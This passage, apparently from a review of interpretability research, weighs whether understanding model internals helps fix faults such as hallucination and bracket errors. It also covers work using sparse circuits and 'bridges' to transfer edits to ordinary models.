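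Experiments with vision-language models come close to showing that inspecting a model helps reduce hallucination. When Jiang and colleagues disabled the heads they had identified as causing hallucination, errors also fell on a second benchmark. Disabling random heads had little effect, so the improvement depended on identifying the right ones. However, this comparison does not show whether fine-tuning on the same questions would have worked better.

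For reasoning, the clearest case comes from Wen and colleagues, who used a penalty to make their bracket models more accurate on long strings. The penalty was a targeted fix for a known fault, but it was tested in a two-layer model on an artificial task.

On the one-bit memory task, attention sharpening targeted a suspected mechanism but helped much less than adding rare strings to the training data. Adding the strings required no knowledge of the models' internals.

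Knowing the mechanism could be more valuable when developers cannot easily collect examples of the failure. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a promising case because it let them predict which inputs would cause errors before testing them. They used these predictions to make the model fail but did not try to repair it.

They also took a first step towards applying sparse circuits to ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. This shows that an edit can carry over from a readable model to a less readable one, although this edit introduced an error rather than repairing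 one.
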